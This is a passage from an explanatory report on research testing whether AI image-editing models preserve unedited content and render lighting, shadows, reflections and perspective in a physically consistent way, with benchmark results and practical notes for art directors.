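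The test used 252 photographs, with ten local edits each. A vision-language model rated how well the rest of the picture was preserved, on a scale of 1 to 5. The image model scored 3.03 before retraining and 3.85 after. Retraining also kept unedited objects and backgrounds closer to the original by two other measures. The score for following instructions didn't change significantly (3.31 before, 3.38 after), so the model didn't become more consistent by leaving edits out.

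Two of their comparisons show why preservation needs to be measured together with the requested change. In one, the retrained model also received the original picture at every edit. Consistency rose to 4.08, but the score for instructions fell to 2.80 because the model undid earlier edits. For example, a stool it had turned yellow became blue again. The other used an automatic version of the pixel composite, which restores any pixel that an edit changed only slightly. This raised the ordinary model's consistency to 3.32, but when the researchers removed ten objects from a garage one after another, the method left pale, blocky patches on the wall. It could also easily erase a faint glow added to a café wall, because that is a slight change too.

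The retrained model still made mistakes. When asked to make a hiker smile, it removed the sunglasses that an earlier edit had added. An art director can avoid some drift without retraining by pasting each approved change into the original file. The untouched areas then pass through the model at most once, however many rounds the job takes. Sending several corrections together, starting from the approved picture, also reduces the number of times the model redraws it, but OpenAI advises requesting one change at a time.

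### Designers who preferred to redraw the picture

Exact preservation isn't every professional's top priority. In *GenTune*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied environment designers, who create settings for games, animation and film. They first interviewed and observed five professionals and five students. Many disliked inpainting because the new part didn't match the old in lighting, style or proportion. One said the rest of the picture had survived but "the materials were completely wrong", and would rather have started over. Others found it quicker to repaint the area themselves in Photoshop.

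The researchers built a tool called GenTune in response. It expands a short request into a long prompt and generates a picture with FLUX 1.1 Pro Ultra. The designer then clicks on something in the picture, such as a car, and the tool finds the matching words in the prompt. If the designer asks for a tram instead, GenTune changes only those words and regenerates the whole picture with the same seed. It can also inpaint the selected area with FLUX Fill, or show both results side by side.

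Twenty designers, 15 of them professionals, compared this with a baseline that had a similar screen and showed the same long prompts, but left them to find the relevant words themselves. In the baseline, they could edit the picture by chatting with a language model, or select an area and inpaint it with FLUX Fill. Each designer used both systems to revise a picture of either the Hanging Gardens or a floating monastery, following one instruction for the whole picture and three for particular areas. The researchers varied the order of the systems and the topics.

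On seven-point scales, the designers rated GenTune higher than the baseline for how effectively they could refine the picture (by 1.2 points on average, p = 0.002) and for the quality of the result (p = 0.003). They also finished sooner with GenTune, averaging 9.2 minutes and 5.3 rounds, compared with 12.5 minutes and 6.8 rounds for the baseline. Of their 80 edits with GenTune, 47 changed the prompt and 33 used inpainting.

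This is good evidence that a mask and a chat box are an awkward way to revise a complicated scene, but weaker evidence that GenTune preserves the rest of a picture better. The designers judged their own results, no outside art director compared them, and nobody measured how much had changed outside the edited areas. The baseline also didn't include a current whole-picture editor, and the researchers left out ChatGPT because they considered it unsuitable for complex environments. In a separate example, ChatGPT's March 2025 image editor lost architectural detail when asked to add prayer flags to some towers, but OpenAI has replaced that model several times.

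The preference for redrawing depends largely on what the picture is for. When one designer replaced a car with a tram, GenTune also added the overhead wires, which wouldn't have fit inside a mask around the car. That was a welcome surprise in a picture meant to guide the people who build a 3D scene, and most designers accepted small changes elsewhere in exchange for a coherent picture.

For other designers, GenTune changed parts of the image they wanted to keep. One wanted to replace a single blackboard with a painting, and GenTune replaced all of them. Another asked for a straw rope on a shrine, and the gate disappeared. Inpainting came closer to what that designer wanted. A third said a building they liked had disappeared. One participant pointed out that clients often demand complete consistency, so even minor structural changes may be unacceptable.

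The same conflict appeared when three designers used GenTune on commercial work for three days. One expected a job to take eight hours and finished it in two. But adding a giant robot to a film scene took more than twenty images, because the client had already approved the layout and each new prompt changed too much of it. Both studios kept using the tool and had made more than 40 environments with it by the time the researchers reported their results.

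The order of the edits also mattered. A new prompt could regenerate the picture and erase local repairs made by inpainting, so designers made the large changes first and inpainted last. This works for an artist who controls the whole process, but an art director often gets comments in the opposite order, with a client approving the small details and then asking for a different time of day.

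## Do models light a scene correctly?

Changing the time of day changes the light on every surface in a picture. In the café job, the client might approve the handshake and the brown strap, then decide to set the scene in the late afternoon. The window light would have to be lower and warmer, and the watch, the cup and the two people would need longer shadows.

There are three ways to judge the lighting in an image. It is correct if a real window and real lamps could have produced it, plausible if viewers notice nothing wrong, and as directed if it matches the art director's note, which asked for low, warm light from the left. An image can meet one of these standards and fail another. A model could light the whole café correctly from a window on the right, but the art director couldn't use the image. A photographer who adds a reshot watch to an earlier frame may produce light that the café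 never had at any one moment, and the art director may still be delighted with it.

Researchers have mostly measured correct light, because they can check it against a real photograph.

### Grey balls in real rooms

Visual effects crews often photograph a plain grey ball on a film set to record the light there. It works as a light probe because every point on the ball faces a different way, and a matte surface is brightest where it faces the light:

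*brightness* = *strength of the light* × cos(*angle between the light and the direction the surface faces*)

A point facing the light gets its full strength, a point turned 60° away gets half, and a point at 90° gets none. A viewer can therefore work out the light's direction from the shading on the ball.

*Shedding Light* (Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues, 2026) used this to test 16 image models. The researchers started with existing photographs of about a thousand rooms, each lit by a motorized flash pointed in different directions. Every photograph included a real grey ball and a real chrome one. The researchers covered both with flat grey discs, so the models couldn't copy them, and asked for matte grey balls in their place. Software then adjusted the material and lighting of a rendered ball until it looked like the generated one. The error is the angle between the direction of the light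 on the generated ball and its direction on the real one.

| Model | Released | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Fill [dev] | November 2024 | 11.4° |
| Z-Image Turbo | November 2025 | 11.9° |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 9B | January 2026 | 15.7° |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | November 2025 | 15.8° |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 4B | January 2026 | 16.7° |
| HiDream-E1.1 | July 2025 | 24.8° |
| Hunyuan 2.1 | September 2025 | 28.2° |
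| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | October 2024 | 34.8° |

The table includes the two best models and the three worst. Nano Banana 2 and the original Nano Banana did slightly worse than the best two. If the café's window is low, an error of 11.4° moves the tip of a 10-centimetre shadow by about 2 centimetres, and an error of 34.8° moves it by about 6.

The best results are close to the limit of what this method can measure. When the researchers ran their software on the real grey balls, the light direction it gave differed by a median of 9.35° from the one they had worked out from each ball's highlight. A person who marked the light by hand on some of the photographs was off by about the same amount. FLUX.1 Fill's 11.4° error may therefore be largely measurement error, and any improvement by a better model would be hard to detect with this test. Stable Diffusion 3.5's error was three times as large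 as FLUX.1 Fill's, a difference that measurement error can't explain.

The direction of the light mattered as much as the choice of model. Without the three worst models, the median error was about 12° for light from the front or from above, 20° to 23° for light from either side, and 42° for light from above and behind. Models tended to draw the light closer to the front than it really was. The real light had typically moved about 18° to the side for every 10° that the light on the generated balls moved.

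This bias is awkward for advertising because photographers often light a product from the side to bring out its texture, or from behind to give it a bright edge, and the models handle those directions worst. If the window light in the café shifts towards the camera, the watch will look flatter than the art director intended, even though the picture has no obvious errors.

A model could shade a ball fairly well by copying the shading on whatever stands next to it, without accounting for the room. To check for this, the researchers compared the two balls in each picture, which the flash lit from different angles. For 12 of the 16 models, the median error in the angle between the light on one ball and the light on the other was 5° or less. This is some evidence that models adjust the light to an object's position, but it is limited because overestimates and underestimates cancel out in this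 median.

Colour was easier. Giroux and colleagues measured the tint of each ball on two scales, *a* from green to red and *b* from blue to yellow, and combined the differences from the real ball:

*colour error* = √[(*difference in a*)² + (*difference in b*)²]

People can barely detect an error of 1 between two colours side by side. Differences become noticeable between 3 and 6, and above 6 people see two different colours. Every model had a median error below 6. FLUX.1 Fill and Hunyuan 2.1 were below 3, and Nano Banana 2 was close to 3. The measure leaves out brightness, because a pale ball in dim light can look the same as a dark ball in bright light.

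Hunyuan 2.1 got the colour of the light right but was among the worst for its direction. Z-Image Turbo was nearly the best for direction but considerably worse than FLUX.1 Fill for colour. To match the colour, a model only has to pick up the tint of the surroundings, so an art director can't assume that a new object with the right warmth also has the right shadows.

Lighting accuracy didn't improve over time. The test included models released as late as February 2026, but none beat FLUX.1 Fill, from November 2024. Size didn't help either, as FLUX.2 [dev], with 32 billion parameters, did no better than FLUX.2 [klein] 9B, with 9 billion. Giroux and colleagues suggest that developers train models to produce attractive pictures, and that accurate light is only a by-product.

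This is a reasonable guess, although comparing the FLUX generations isn't entirely fair because the test requires inpainting, which FLUX.1 Fill specialises in, while the FLUX.2 models handle many tasks. But across the whole test, inpainting models had no clear advantage over editing models.

All the scenes were indoors with one main light, so the results don't cover sunlight or a café with a window and three lamps. A grey ball is also much simpler than a watch.

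### What viewers notice

An error of 16° is hard for people to see. Giroux and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment by Lopez-Moreno and colleagues, in which people tried to pick out the computer-generated shape that was lit from a different direction than the others. They did no better than chance until the difference reached about 30°. With real objects in complicated scenes, the threshold was between 30° and 40°. Tan and colleagues suggested a limit of 40° in a 2015 study of outdoor composites.

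Only one of the 16 models, Stable Diffusion 3.5, had a median error above 30°. Giroux and colleagues conclude that most viewers probably wouldn't notice the typical error. If so, most of these models light a typical picture plausibly, though not necessarily correctly.

This is less reassuring for difficult lighting. For light from above and behind, the median error was 42°, so in more than half of those cases the light was wrong by an amount that people can often see. The thresholds are also rough. As Giroux and colleagues point out, the perception experiments used few scenes and light directions, and their shapes and materials differed from those in the photographs.

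A retoucher who deliberately compares shadows may also notice more than someone seeing a picture for the first time. The experiments tested whether people could spot an object lit differently from its surroundings. An art director with a written brief has an easier job, because the brief specifies where the light should come from.

### Switching a lamp on and off

In the grey-ball test, the model adds an object to a room that is already lit. *Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?* (Küchler, Feiden and colleagues, 2026) instead tests changes to the light while the objects stay the same. It uses 1,000 pairs of photographs, mostly of furnished interiors, in which a round bulb on a floor stand is off in one and on in the other. The model receives one photograph and has to produce the other. The bulb and its stand are visible in both, so the input shows where the light should come from.

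The researchers couldn't simply compare pixels, because a model might switch on a brighter bulb than the real one, or darken the whole picture as a photographer would to avoid overexposure. Three standard measures of similarity sometimes ranked an unchanged photograph, with the lamp still off, above a successful edit. The researchers therefore made their own score, which works like this when a model turns the lamp on:

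1. The software divides the brightness of each spot in the lit picture by its brightness in the unlit one. A ratio of 3 means that the lamp made the spot three times as bright.
2. It subtracts the median ratio from every ratio, then divides by the typical deviation, which is the median distance from that median.
3. It does this for the real photograph and the model's picture, and takes the average difference between the two sets of values.

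Five spots are enough to show the effect:

| Picture | Ratios at five spots | Median | Typical deviation | Standardised values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | 1, 2, 3, 5, 9 | 3 | 2 | −1, −0.5, 0, 1, 3 |
| Model with a lamp twice as bright | 1, 3, 5, 9, 17 | 5 | 4 | −1, −0.5, 0, 1, 3 |
| The same picture at half the exposure | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 4.5, 8.5 | 2.5 | 2 | −1, −0.5, 0, 1, 3 |
| Model with light in the wrong place | 1, 2, 5, 3, 9 | 3 | 2 | −1, −0.5, 1, 0, 3 |

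The brighter lamp and the darker exposure both score a perfect 0 because the light falls in the right places. In the last row, the model swapped the light on two spots, so two of the five values are off by 1, which gives an error of 0.4.

Here are the average errors for six models:

| Model | Turning on, best 80% of pictures | Turning on, all pictures | Turning off, best 80% | Turning off, all pictures |
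|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.81 | 1.25 | 0.77 | 1.01 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 0.88 | 1.38 | 0.87 | 1.13 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit 2511 | 1.24 | 1.79 | 0.98 | 1.19 |
| FLUX.2 [max] | 1.57 | 2.19 | 1.30 | 1.51 |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | 1.75 | 2.64 | 2.14 | 2.42 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 2.34 | 3.01 | 1.89 | 2.09 |

The main ranking leaves out the worst 20% of each model's pictures, to exclude cases where the model misunderstood the task. This hardly changes the order, but it makes the models look better. With all the pictures included, Nano Banana Pro's error for turning the lamp on rises by about half. Küchler and colleagues checked by eye that every model did what they asked in well over 80% of pictures, so the discarded fifth may include real lighting failures as well as misunderstandings, and a studio would have to deal with both.

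Nano Banana Pro did very well by this measure. Küchler and colleagues call the best models "remarkably consistent" with real-world physics, and their examples include convincing new shadows and reflections, such as an extra shadow that Nano Banana 2 gave a flying dove on the wall of a room. Other pictures contained obvious mistakes. FLUX.2 [max] switched off a lamp but left the staircase shadows that the lamp had cast. GPT Image 1.5 turned on a lamp beside a plant but left the plant dark. When Qwen-Image-Edit switched off a lamp, it also altered a highlight and some chair shadows that came from other light.

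All six models did worst where the lamp's light was weak. The researchers divided each scene into six bands according to how much light the bulb added, and the errors grew steadily from the brightest band to the dimmest. The researchers think errors may accumulate as the light travels further and bounces off more surfaces. If so, a model could light the area around a new lamp in the café correctly but the far corner of the room badly.

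The models differed most on mirrors when they turned the lamp on, and none correctly lit a glass cabinet full of glasses. These results don't establish that mirrors and glass are harder than other materials, because the score penalizes a missing highlight far more than a missing shadow. A missing highlight removes a lot of light from the image, while a missing shadow adds only a little.

The shape of the lamp mattered too. In an additional set of photographs, Nano Banana Pro's error when turning on a lamp was 1.21 with the round bulb, 2.16 with a shaded lamp and 3.61 with a light bar. A shade blocks some of the light, and the model has to estimate how much. Turning such lamps off did not cause the same problem, since the photograph already shows where their light falls. An art director may therefore get better results by photographing a lamp lit and asking the model to turn it off than by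 photographing it unlit and asking the model to turn it on.

With two lamps, every model had a lower error on this score when it switched both in one edit than in two. Nano Banana Pro's error for turning both on was 0.74 in one edit and 1.31 in two. This fits the evidence that mistakes build up over successive edits, so the usual advice to request one change at a time may not suit lighting.

The score ignores changes in overall exposure and white balance, which is a drawback for client work because an art director who asks for a lamp to be switched off may not want the rest of the picture to become bluer or brighter. Küchler and colleagues recalculated the errors with a penalty for such changes. Nano Banana Pro stayed in first place, while the FLUX and GPT models fell further behind the other three because they often altered the whole picture. GPT Image 1.5 had an error of 16.5 for turning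 the lamp off, compared with 4.2 for Nano Banana Pro. Somebody who keeps the original photograph on another layer could correct a uniform change in exposure in seconds, but repainting a shadow that falls the wrong way takes much longer.

### Judges that preferred the generated picture

Many tests use a vision-language model to judge the results, which costs less than photographing real lamps. PICABench, a test of physical realism in edited pictures, uses this method and ranks GPT Image 1.5 first in most categories, but that model came last in the lamp test.

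Küchler and colleagues tested whether such judges could replace their measurements by showing Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 pairs of pictures with the lamp on. Each pair contained the real photograph and a generated picture, and the judge had to choose the one with more realistic lighting. Random guessing would pick the real photograph half the time.

| Generated picture from | Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the real photograph | GPT-5.5 chose the real photograph |
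|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 65.7% | 48.6% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 76.0% | 66.0% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit 2511 | 65.4% | 73.3% |
| FLUX.2 [max] | 24.6% | 28.0% |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | 60.3% | 66.6% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 65.9% | 67.6% |

Both judges preferred FLUX.2 [max]'s version to the real photograph almost three times out of four, although FLUX.2 [max] ranked only fourth for accuracy. Their choices weren't based on the physical accuracy of the light. A studio that uses a vision-language model to approve pictures automatically could therefore reject the more accurate picture.

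People agreed with the measurements better. In a small study, 19 participants made 970 comparisons between two models' attempts at the same task. They chose the picture with the lower intensity error 70% of the time for turning the lamp on and 69% for turning it off. Agreement rose to about 80% when the two errors were furthest apart. When the errors were nearly equal, it fell to 64% for turning the lamp on and to chance for turning it off. The gap between Nano Banana Pro and Nano Banana 2 is therefore probably too small for most viewers to see, but the gap between either of them and GPT Image 1.5 should often be visible.

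### Why the two papers sound different

Giroux and colleagues report that lighting hasn't improved in years, while Küchler and colleagues are impressed by how well the best models handle it. Both can be right because they tested different tasks. In the grey-ball test, the flash is usually outside the picture, so the model has to infer its position from shadows and highlights and then shade a new object. In the lamp test, the bulb and the surfaces it lights are already in the picture, and the model has to spread light from that known point.

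The measurements also differ. An angle has a fixed meaning, and perception research gives a rough idea of how large it can get before people notice. The lamp score has no such threshold, so it is more useful for ranking models than for judging whether any of them is good enough. Küchler and colleagues also tested only fairly recent models, so their results can't show whether lighting has improved.

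Only two models, FLUX.2 [dev] and Nano Banana 2, appear in both tests in the same version, and Nano Banana 2 did better in both. Nano Banana Pro won the lamp test and FLUX.1 Fill won the grey-ball test, but neither model was included in both tests.

Neither test includes ChatGPT Images 2.5, GPT-Image-2.6, FLUX 3 or 3.1, Ideogram 4.6, Midjourney 8.2 or Nano Banana 2.1. Testing FLUX 3 would be especially useful, because a grey ball would be an easy way to check whether its training on video and sound has helped. The lack of progress up to February 2026 suggests that better-looking pictures from newer models may not mean better lighting, but it doesn't show that their lighting hasn't improved.

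### Three movable lights in Photoshop

Photoshop's Relight lets users change the light in a picture much as a photographer would by moving a lamp. Adobe released a test version on 28 September 2026, described on its community site in *Relight is now available in Photoshop Beta!* (Durocher, 2026). Relight replaces the existing light in a picture with up to three new lights, which the user can drag around the canvas or beyond its edges. Each has settings for intensity, colour and diffusion, which controls how soft the shadows are. The result goes on a separate layer above the untouched original.

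While the user moves the lights, Photoshop shows a free low-resolution preview. Clicking "Done" produces the full-size version for 30 credits, and each later revision costs another 30. Adobe advertises "full control" over the light's position, colour and intensity.

Hands-on tests support part of that claim. Fstoppers' *Photoshop's Relight Moves Light in Finished Photos* (2026) describes experiments by Jesús Ramirez, who runs a Photoshop training channel and spent more than 1,500 credits on the test version. On a plain portrait, he could turn the original light down to zero and move a new one across the face, and the highlights and shadows moved with it. Placing the light behind the subject produced a bright rim along one edge, as it would in a studio.

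Relight did poorly on landscapes. After Ramirez removed the original light, the new light looked more like a flashlight than the sun, and softening it barely helped. Relight also treats any visible light source as part of the scene, so when he turned everything down in a room with a window, the window kept glowing. In the café, Relight could probably dim the light from the hanging lamp, but the lamp itself would still look lit until somebody removed it.

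The released version, in Photoshop 2027, has similar strengths. Ricard (2026), in *Relight and Generative Restyle in Photoshop*, found that it worked best for subtle changes to portraits. In a demonstration by Adobe, moving the light made a woman's hand cast a shadow on her face that wasn't in the original photograph. A brightness filter couldn't do that, because it doesn't account for the hand being in front of the face. But when Ricard tried to colour a bed with a new light, he could colour the part in front of the subject but not the part behind her.

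The light's depth seems to be the hardest thing to control. Users drag the light across a flat picture and set its distance with a separate slider. One user who replied to Durocher called the feature impressive but found it clumsy to place a light in front of or behind an object, and asked for a 3D view showing the light's position. The art director in the café job might want the light to pass between the watch and the people behind it, but the canvas doesn't show that gap of perhaps a metre.

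The feature also loses fine detail, which on a watch dial could matter more than the light. Adobe says the final version has as many pixels as the original, but Ramirez found that hair and texture looked softer at full size. Fstoppers suspects that Photoshop generates a smaller picture and enlarges it. The user who replied to Durocher also noticed a loss of detail and didn't consider the feature ready for professional work.

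PHLEARN's *Relight in Photoshop* (2026), a tutorial that tries the tool on a composite of a hiker, recommends Photoshop's Lighten mode to keep the detail. This mode shows the brighter of the two layers at each point, so the sharper original stays visible wherever Relight hasn't added light. But Lighten can't make anything darker, so it would hide the new shadow of the hand on the face, which was the most impressive part of the demonstration.

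These differences help explain why professionals disagree. Two days after the test version appeared, Foley (2026), in *Photoshop's controversial new AI tool is dividing opinion*, asked whether Relight transforms retouching or turns people into video game characters. Both reactions make sense. Someone who views a relit portrait on a phone will see believable shadows. A retoucher who zooms in on skin and hair for a magazine page will see that Relight has redrawn the person, and may prefer to start from a flatter photograph with real pores.

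Some of the disagreement is also about when to use Relight. Fstoppers suggests sketching a lighting setup in the free preview before renting equipment or booking a studio. That is a sensible use even if Relight's full-size pictures are too soft to print. Showing a client the preview for approval is riskier, because the final version can look different.

### Asking for a particular light

Other tools are designed to produce plausible light and leave the user with little control over it. According to The Decoder, Photoshop's Harmonize automatically matches an added object's colour, lighting and shadows to the picture around it. Adobe says the reference-image option in Generative Fill now adjusts an object's lighting too. This may be enough control for an art director who only wants the reshot watch to look as if it belongs in the café, but it won't help if the café itself has the wrong light.

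Vividon, a plugin for Photoshop, lets users choose from more than 100 lighting styles, such as film noir or a theatre spotlight. PetaPixel's *Vividon’s New Photoshop Plugin Uses AI to Change Photo Lighting* (2026) describes a feature called Match, which is supposed to copy the lighting from one picture to another. That would suit art directors, who often show photographers a picture and ask for the same light. These are the company's claims, though, and a lighting style doesn't specify where the light comes from, since "film noir" might mean hard shadows from the left or from the right.

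Changing the wording of the prompt has had little effect in the tests so far. Giroux and colleagues tried four versions of their prompt on four models, from "two grey spheres" to a careful description of how the spheres should respond to the light, and found no significant difference in the accuracy of the light direction. Küchler and colleagues told the models that the bulb shone equally in all directions, which made the results slightly worse for most of them. In both tests, the prompts described light that the models should have been able to infer without the description. A prompt that asks for new light, such as "late afternoon sun from the left", might have more effect, but neither test covers this.

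Neither test therefore checks what an art director cares about most, which is whether the light ends up where they asked for it. A model asked for a dim orange lamp could produce a bright white one and still score perfectly for light intensity in the lamp test. Giroux and colleagues mention LumosBench, which does rate relighting by direction, intensity and colour temperature, among other things. But it uses a vision-language model as the judge, and the comparison with real photographs gives little reason to trust such a judge on lighting.

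A better test could mostly reuse the pictures from the grey-ball test, which show each room under more than twenty light directions. A researcher could give a model the photograph lit from the front, ask for light from the left, and compare the result with the real photograph lit from the left. The same test would work for Relight, where the researcher would drag a light into position and then use the grey ball in the room to measure the tool's error in degrees.

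## Do shadows, reflections and objects fit together?

Even if the light comes from the requested side, the cup and the watch can have shadows that no single scene could produce. A picture is physically consistent if its shadows, reflections, perspective and points of contact all agree with one possible scene. Researchers who look for faked photographs have developed ways to check some of these features with little more than a ruler.

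### Three checks with a ruler

American Scientist's *How to Detect Faked Photos* (2017) explains three checks based on the fact that straight lines in a scene stay straight in a photograph unless the lens bends them.

The first uses parallel edges. A point *X* metres to the right of the camera, *Y* metres above it and *Z* metres in front of it appears at this position, measured in pixels from the centre of the picture:

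(*f* · *X* / *Z*, *f* · *Y* / *Z*)

Here *f* is the focal length in pixels, say 1,000. Suppose the two sides of the café table run straight away from the camera, 40 centimetres to the left and right of it and 30 centimetres below it. One metre away, they appear at (−400, −300) and (400, −300), and two metres away at (−200, −150) and (200, −150). Both lines meet at (0, 0), their vanishing point. Any shelf edge parallel to these sides must lead to the same point.

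The second check uses shadows. A point on a shadow, the point on the object that casts it and the light source all lie on one line. Suppose two such lines from the watch meet at a lamp 100 pixels from the left edge of the picture and 900 from the bottom, or (100, 900). If the top of a salt shaker is at (700, 400), its shadow could end at (820, 300), on the line through the lamp and the top of the shaker. If the model puts the end at (820, 250) instead, the line passes 250 pixels above the lamp. The check also works for the sun, but it needs one main light and shadows with clear edges, so it would be hard to apply to soft daylight from a wide café window.

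The third check uses mirrors. A flat mirror makes each object appear as far behind the glass as it is in front, so the lines from points on an object to their reflections are parallel in the scene and share a vanishing point in the picture. Suppose the café mirror faces the camera from three metres away and the cup is two metres from the camera. The reflection looks like a second cup four metres from the camera, so it is half as tall as the real one in the picture. A point on the cup at (150, −150) is reflected at (75, −75), and the line through both points leads to the vanishing point at (0, 0).

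A good picture can fail these checks if the person doing them picks the wrong points. In *Photo forensics from lighting shadows and reflections*, Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, recommends distinct points, such as the corner of a cube, and warns that nearly parallel lines make the meeting point unreliable. Farid notes that people aren't very sensitive to inconsistent shadows and reflections, so a picture can fail the checks and still look fine to a client.

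### Kitchens, cubes and toy dinosaurs

In an early test, *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text* (Farid, 2022) examined 25 pictures for each of three prompts, all generated by OpenAI's DALL·E 2. In the kitchen pictures, the lines between the floor tiles met at one point to within a few pixels, but the lines of the countertop led to a different point in all 25. None of the pictures of three cubes on a sunny pavement had shadows consistent with a single light source. In all but three pictures of a toy dinosaur and its reflection in a vanity mirror, the reflection obviously didn't match the scene.

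Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, tested geometry on a much larger scale. They trained an ordinary classifier to tell photographs from generated pictures, then concentrated on the pictures it couldn't classify reliably, which left fewer clues in colour and texture. They trained three more classifiers without giving them the pictures themselves. One used the outlines of objects and their shadows, another the straight lines, and the third an estimate of how each part of the picture relates to the horizon and vanishing points.

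The three classifiers scored between 0.72 and 0.97. The score is the chance that a classifier rates a random generated picture as more suspicious than a random photograph, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifiers were trained only on pictures from Kandinsky 3 but could also recognise pictures from other models, including DALL·E 3 and Adobe Firefly. Among difficult indoor pictures from Stable Diffusion XL, all three caught the same 54% and missed the same 2%.

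This is strong evidence that the pictures differed from photographs, but not every difference is an error. A model could produce unusual lines without breaking any rule of perspective if it showed rooms straight on more often than photographers do. However, when Sarkar and colleagues mapped which areas had influenced the classifiers, they did find errors, such as two chairs with shadows from different lights.

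Neither test seems to have been repeated on current models, and the newer examples are mostly single pictures. In January 2026, Notebookcheck's *Nano Banana Pro experiment* traced the lines in a generated street scene behind a woman with a banana. The perspective was mostly right, but some lines cut across the storeys of buildings, and those along two buses did not lead to a vanishing point. PetaPixel's *Three Ways to Spot a Fake, AI-Generated ‘Photo’* (2025) shows another picture, which has no coherent vanishing point, and concludes that AI pictures lack them in general. The mostly correct perspective in the Nano Banana Pro picture suggests that this conclusion is too strong.

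### Why a picture can be right in patches

DALL·E 2's pictures were often consistent within a small area but not as a whole. A likely explanation is that diffusion and flow-matching models learn by reducing their average error across the cells of the grid, which includes no separate penalty for lines that miss their vanishing point.

Suppose a model draws a 300-pixel edge of a counter one degree off. The far end moves by about 5 pixels, which hardly changes the average error and few viewers would notice. But if the line is extended to a vanishing point 2,000 pixels away, it misses by about 35 pixels. To pass the check, the edges of the counter, floor and shelf have to point to the same vanishing point to within a fraction of a degree. A transformer can be this precise, but training does little to penalize such small errors.

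Sarkar and colleagues likewise blame the need to coordinate fine detail over long distances. They suspect that solving it will take a new kind of architecture, not just more training pictures. Farid thought in 2022 that larger models might eventually learn consistent perspective anyway.

There is good evidence that image models have learned something about three-dimensional scenes. Sarkar and colleagues cite earlier studies that found generative models represent depth, the direction surfaces face and which objects support others. *Where Did the Light Come From?* (Morita, Kitada and colleagues, 2026) used an image model to help vision-language models with shadows.

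In one study, researchers removed the shadows from 458 photographs of objects and tested whether people and 19 open vision-language models could tell if each shadow should fall left, right or down the picture. People got 85.7% right. The models averaged 35.6%, barely better than guessing. The researchers then used each model to prompt an image model, FLUX.1 Kontext [dev], to add the missing shadow without specifying a direction. When given the images with the new shadows, the vision-language models averaged 58.9%.

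They might have done better only because a visible shadow is easier to read. To test this, Morita and colleagues repeated the procedure with shadows in random directions, and the answers were no better than chance. Three people also judged FLUX's shadows directly and found that 85.9% pointed the right way. FLUX must therefore have used the rest of the photograph to set the direction of its shadows.

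This shows that an image model can learn part of the physics without learning all of it. In some photographs, the model could copy the direction of other shadows. The test also didn't measure the length or exact angle of the new shadows, so one could point roughly the right way and still fail the ruler check.

Tests of perspective gave a similar result. *The Camera Inside the Editor* (2026) had image-editing models paint checkerboards into pictures, then calculated the camera implied by the painted squares. The calculation was precise for computer-rendered scenes, so the models evidently captured usable spatial information. But the results tended towards a level camera with a lens of roughly 30 mm, and this tendency was stronger in real photographs.

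That tendency could spoil a product composite. Suppose a photographer shoots a café table from three metres away with a 90 mm lens, and a model adds a box 20 centimetres deep as if through a 30 mm lens. A 30 mm lens would give the same framing from only one metre away. The back of the box should look 94% as wide as the front, but the model would make it 83%, so the box would look wrong on that table even though it would look fine by itself.

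Some errors in arrangement arise before the model draws anything. *Can Image Generators Hold a Scene Together When Space Is Broken Apart?* (2026) examined the captions that FLUX 3 Image Klein's prompt expander writes for the network that makes the picture. In one case, the user supplied a layout of nine scattered pieces and asked for a quarter turn. The caption described a regular three-by-three grid with every piece at 0 degrees, so even a picture that followed it exactly would have been wrong.

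### Nine hundred edits

*PICABench* (Pu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of physical consistency in edited pictures. It contains 900 editing tasks in eight categories, and most of its instructions are ordinary requests to add, remove or change something. The hard part is making the rest of the picture match the change, for example by removing an object's shadow along with the object.

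For each task, people marked the areas where physical errors would show. GPT-5 wrote four or five yes-or-no questions about those areas, and people reviewed the questions. After a model edited the picture, GPT-5 looked at each marked area and answered the questions. The score is the percentage of answers that matched the expected ones.

The latest version of the results, from January 2026, covers 13 models. These are the scores of the two best and of an older open model, FLUX.1 Kontext:

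| Category | Example of what has to be right | GPT Image 1.5 | Nano Banana Pro | FLUX.1 Kontext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light propagation | Direction of a shadow | 63.0 | 60.5 | 55.0 |
| Light sources | Colour and softness of an added light | 73.2 | 70.6 | 57.4 |
| Reflection | Object and its mirror image | 68.1 | 70.3 | 57.5 |
| Refraction | Background seen through glass or water | 62.3 | 57.0 | 36.4 |
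| Deformation | Rigid things stay rigid, soft ones bend | 65.5 | 64.8 | 51.8 |
| Causality | What happens when a support goes | 58.5 | 58.7 | 38.1 |
| Global change | Season, weather, time of day | 74.4 | 72.7 | 48.8 |
| Local change | Something melts, burns or gets wet | 71.5 | 70.3 | 47.6 |
| Overall | | 67.1 | 66.2 | 48.9 |

With an overall score of 67, the share of pictures without any error is probably below 67%, because a picture with one wrong shadow can still pass its three other questions. But the models are improving. OpenAI's previous model scored 61.1 and the original Nano Banana 59.9.

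More detailed prompts that also described the physical result raised FLUX.1 Kontext's score from 48.9 to 63.3, and that of Qwen-Image-Edit, an open model from Alibaba, from 58.3 to 68.0. For the café, this would mean writing "remove the lamp, its glow on the wall and its highlight on the watch glass". Such prompts partly give the model the answers to the test, but that isn't a problem for an art director. However, areas outside the edit changed slightly more with these prompts.

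The shadow scores deserve less trust than the rest. When Morita and colleagues tested GPT-5 on choosing between a correct shadow and one pointing the wrong way, it chose correctly only 54% of the time. It is probably better at detecting missing shadows. Pu and colleagues found that their marked areas brought the automatic scores closer to people's judgements, but individual answers about direction may still be wrong.

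They also trained two models on about 105,000 before-and-after pairs from AI-generated videos to improve their grasp of physics. Qwen-Image-Edit's score rose from 58.3 to 62.1 and FLUX.1 Kontext's from 48.9 to 50.6. Training on pairs from real videos instead slightly lowered FLUX.1 Kontext's score, to 47.0. Video can therefore help, as Black Forest Labs hopes it will for FLUX 3, but the choice of examples seems to matter a lot.

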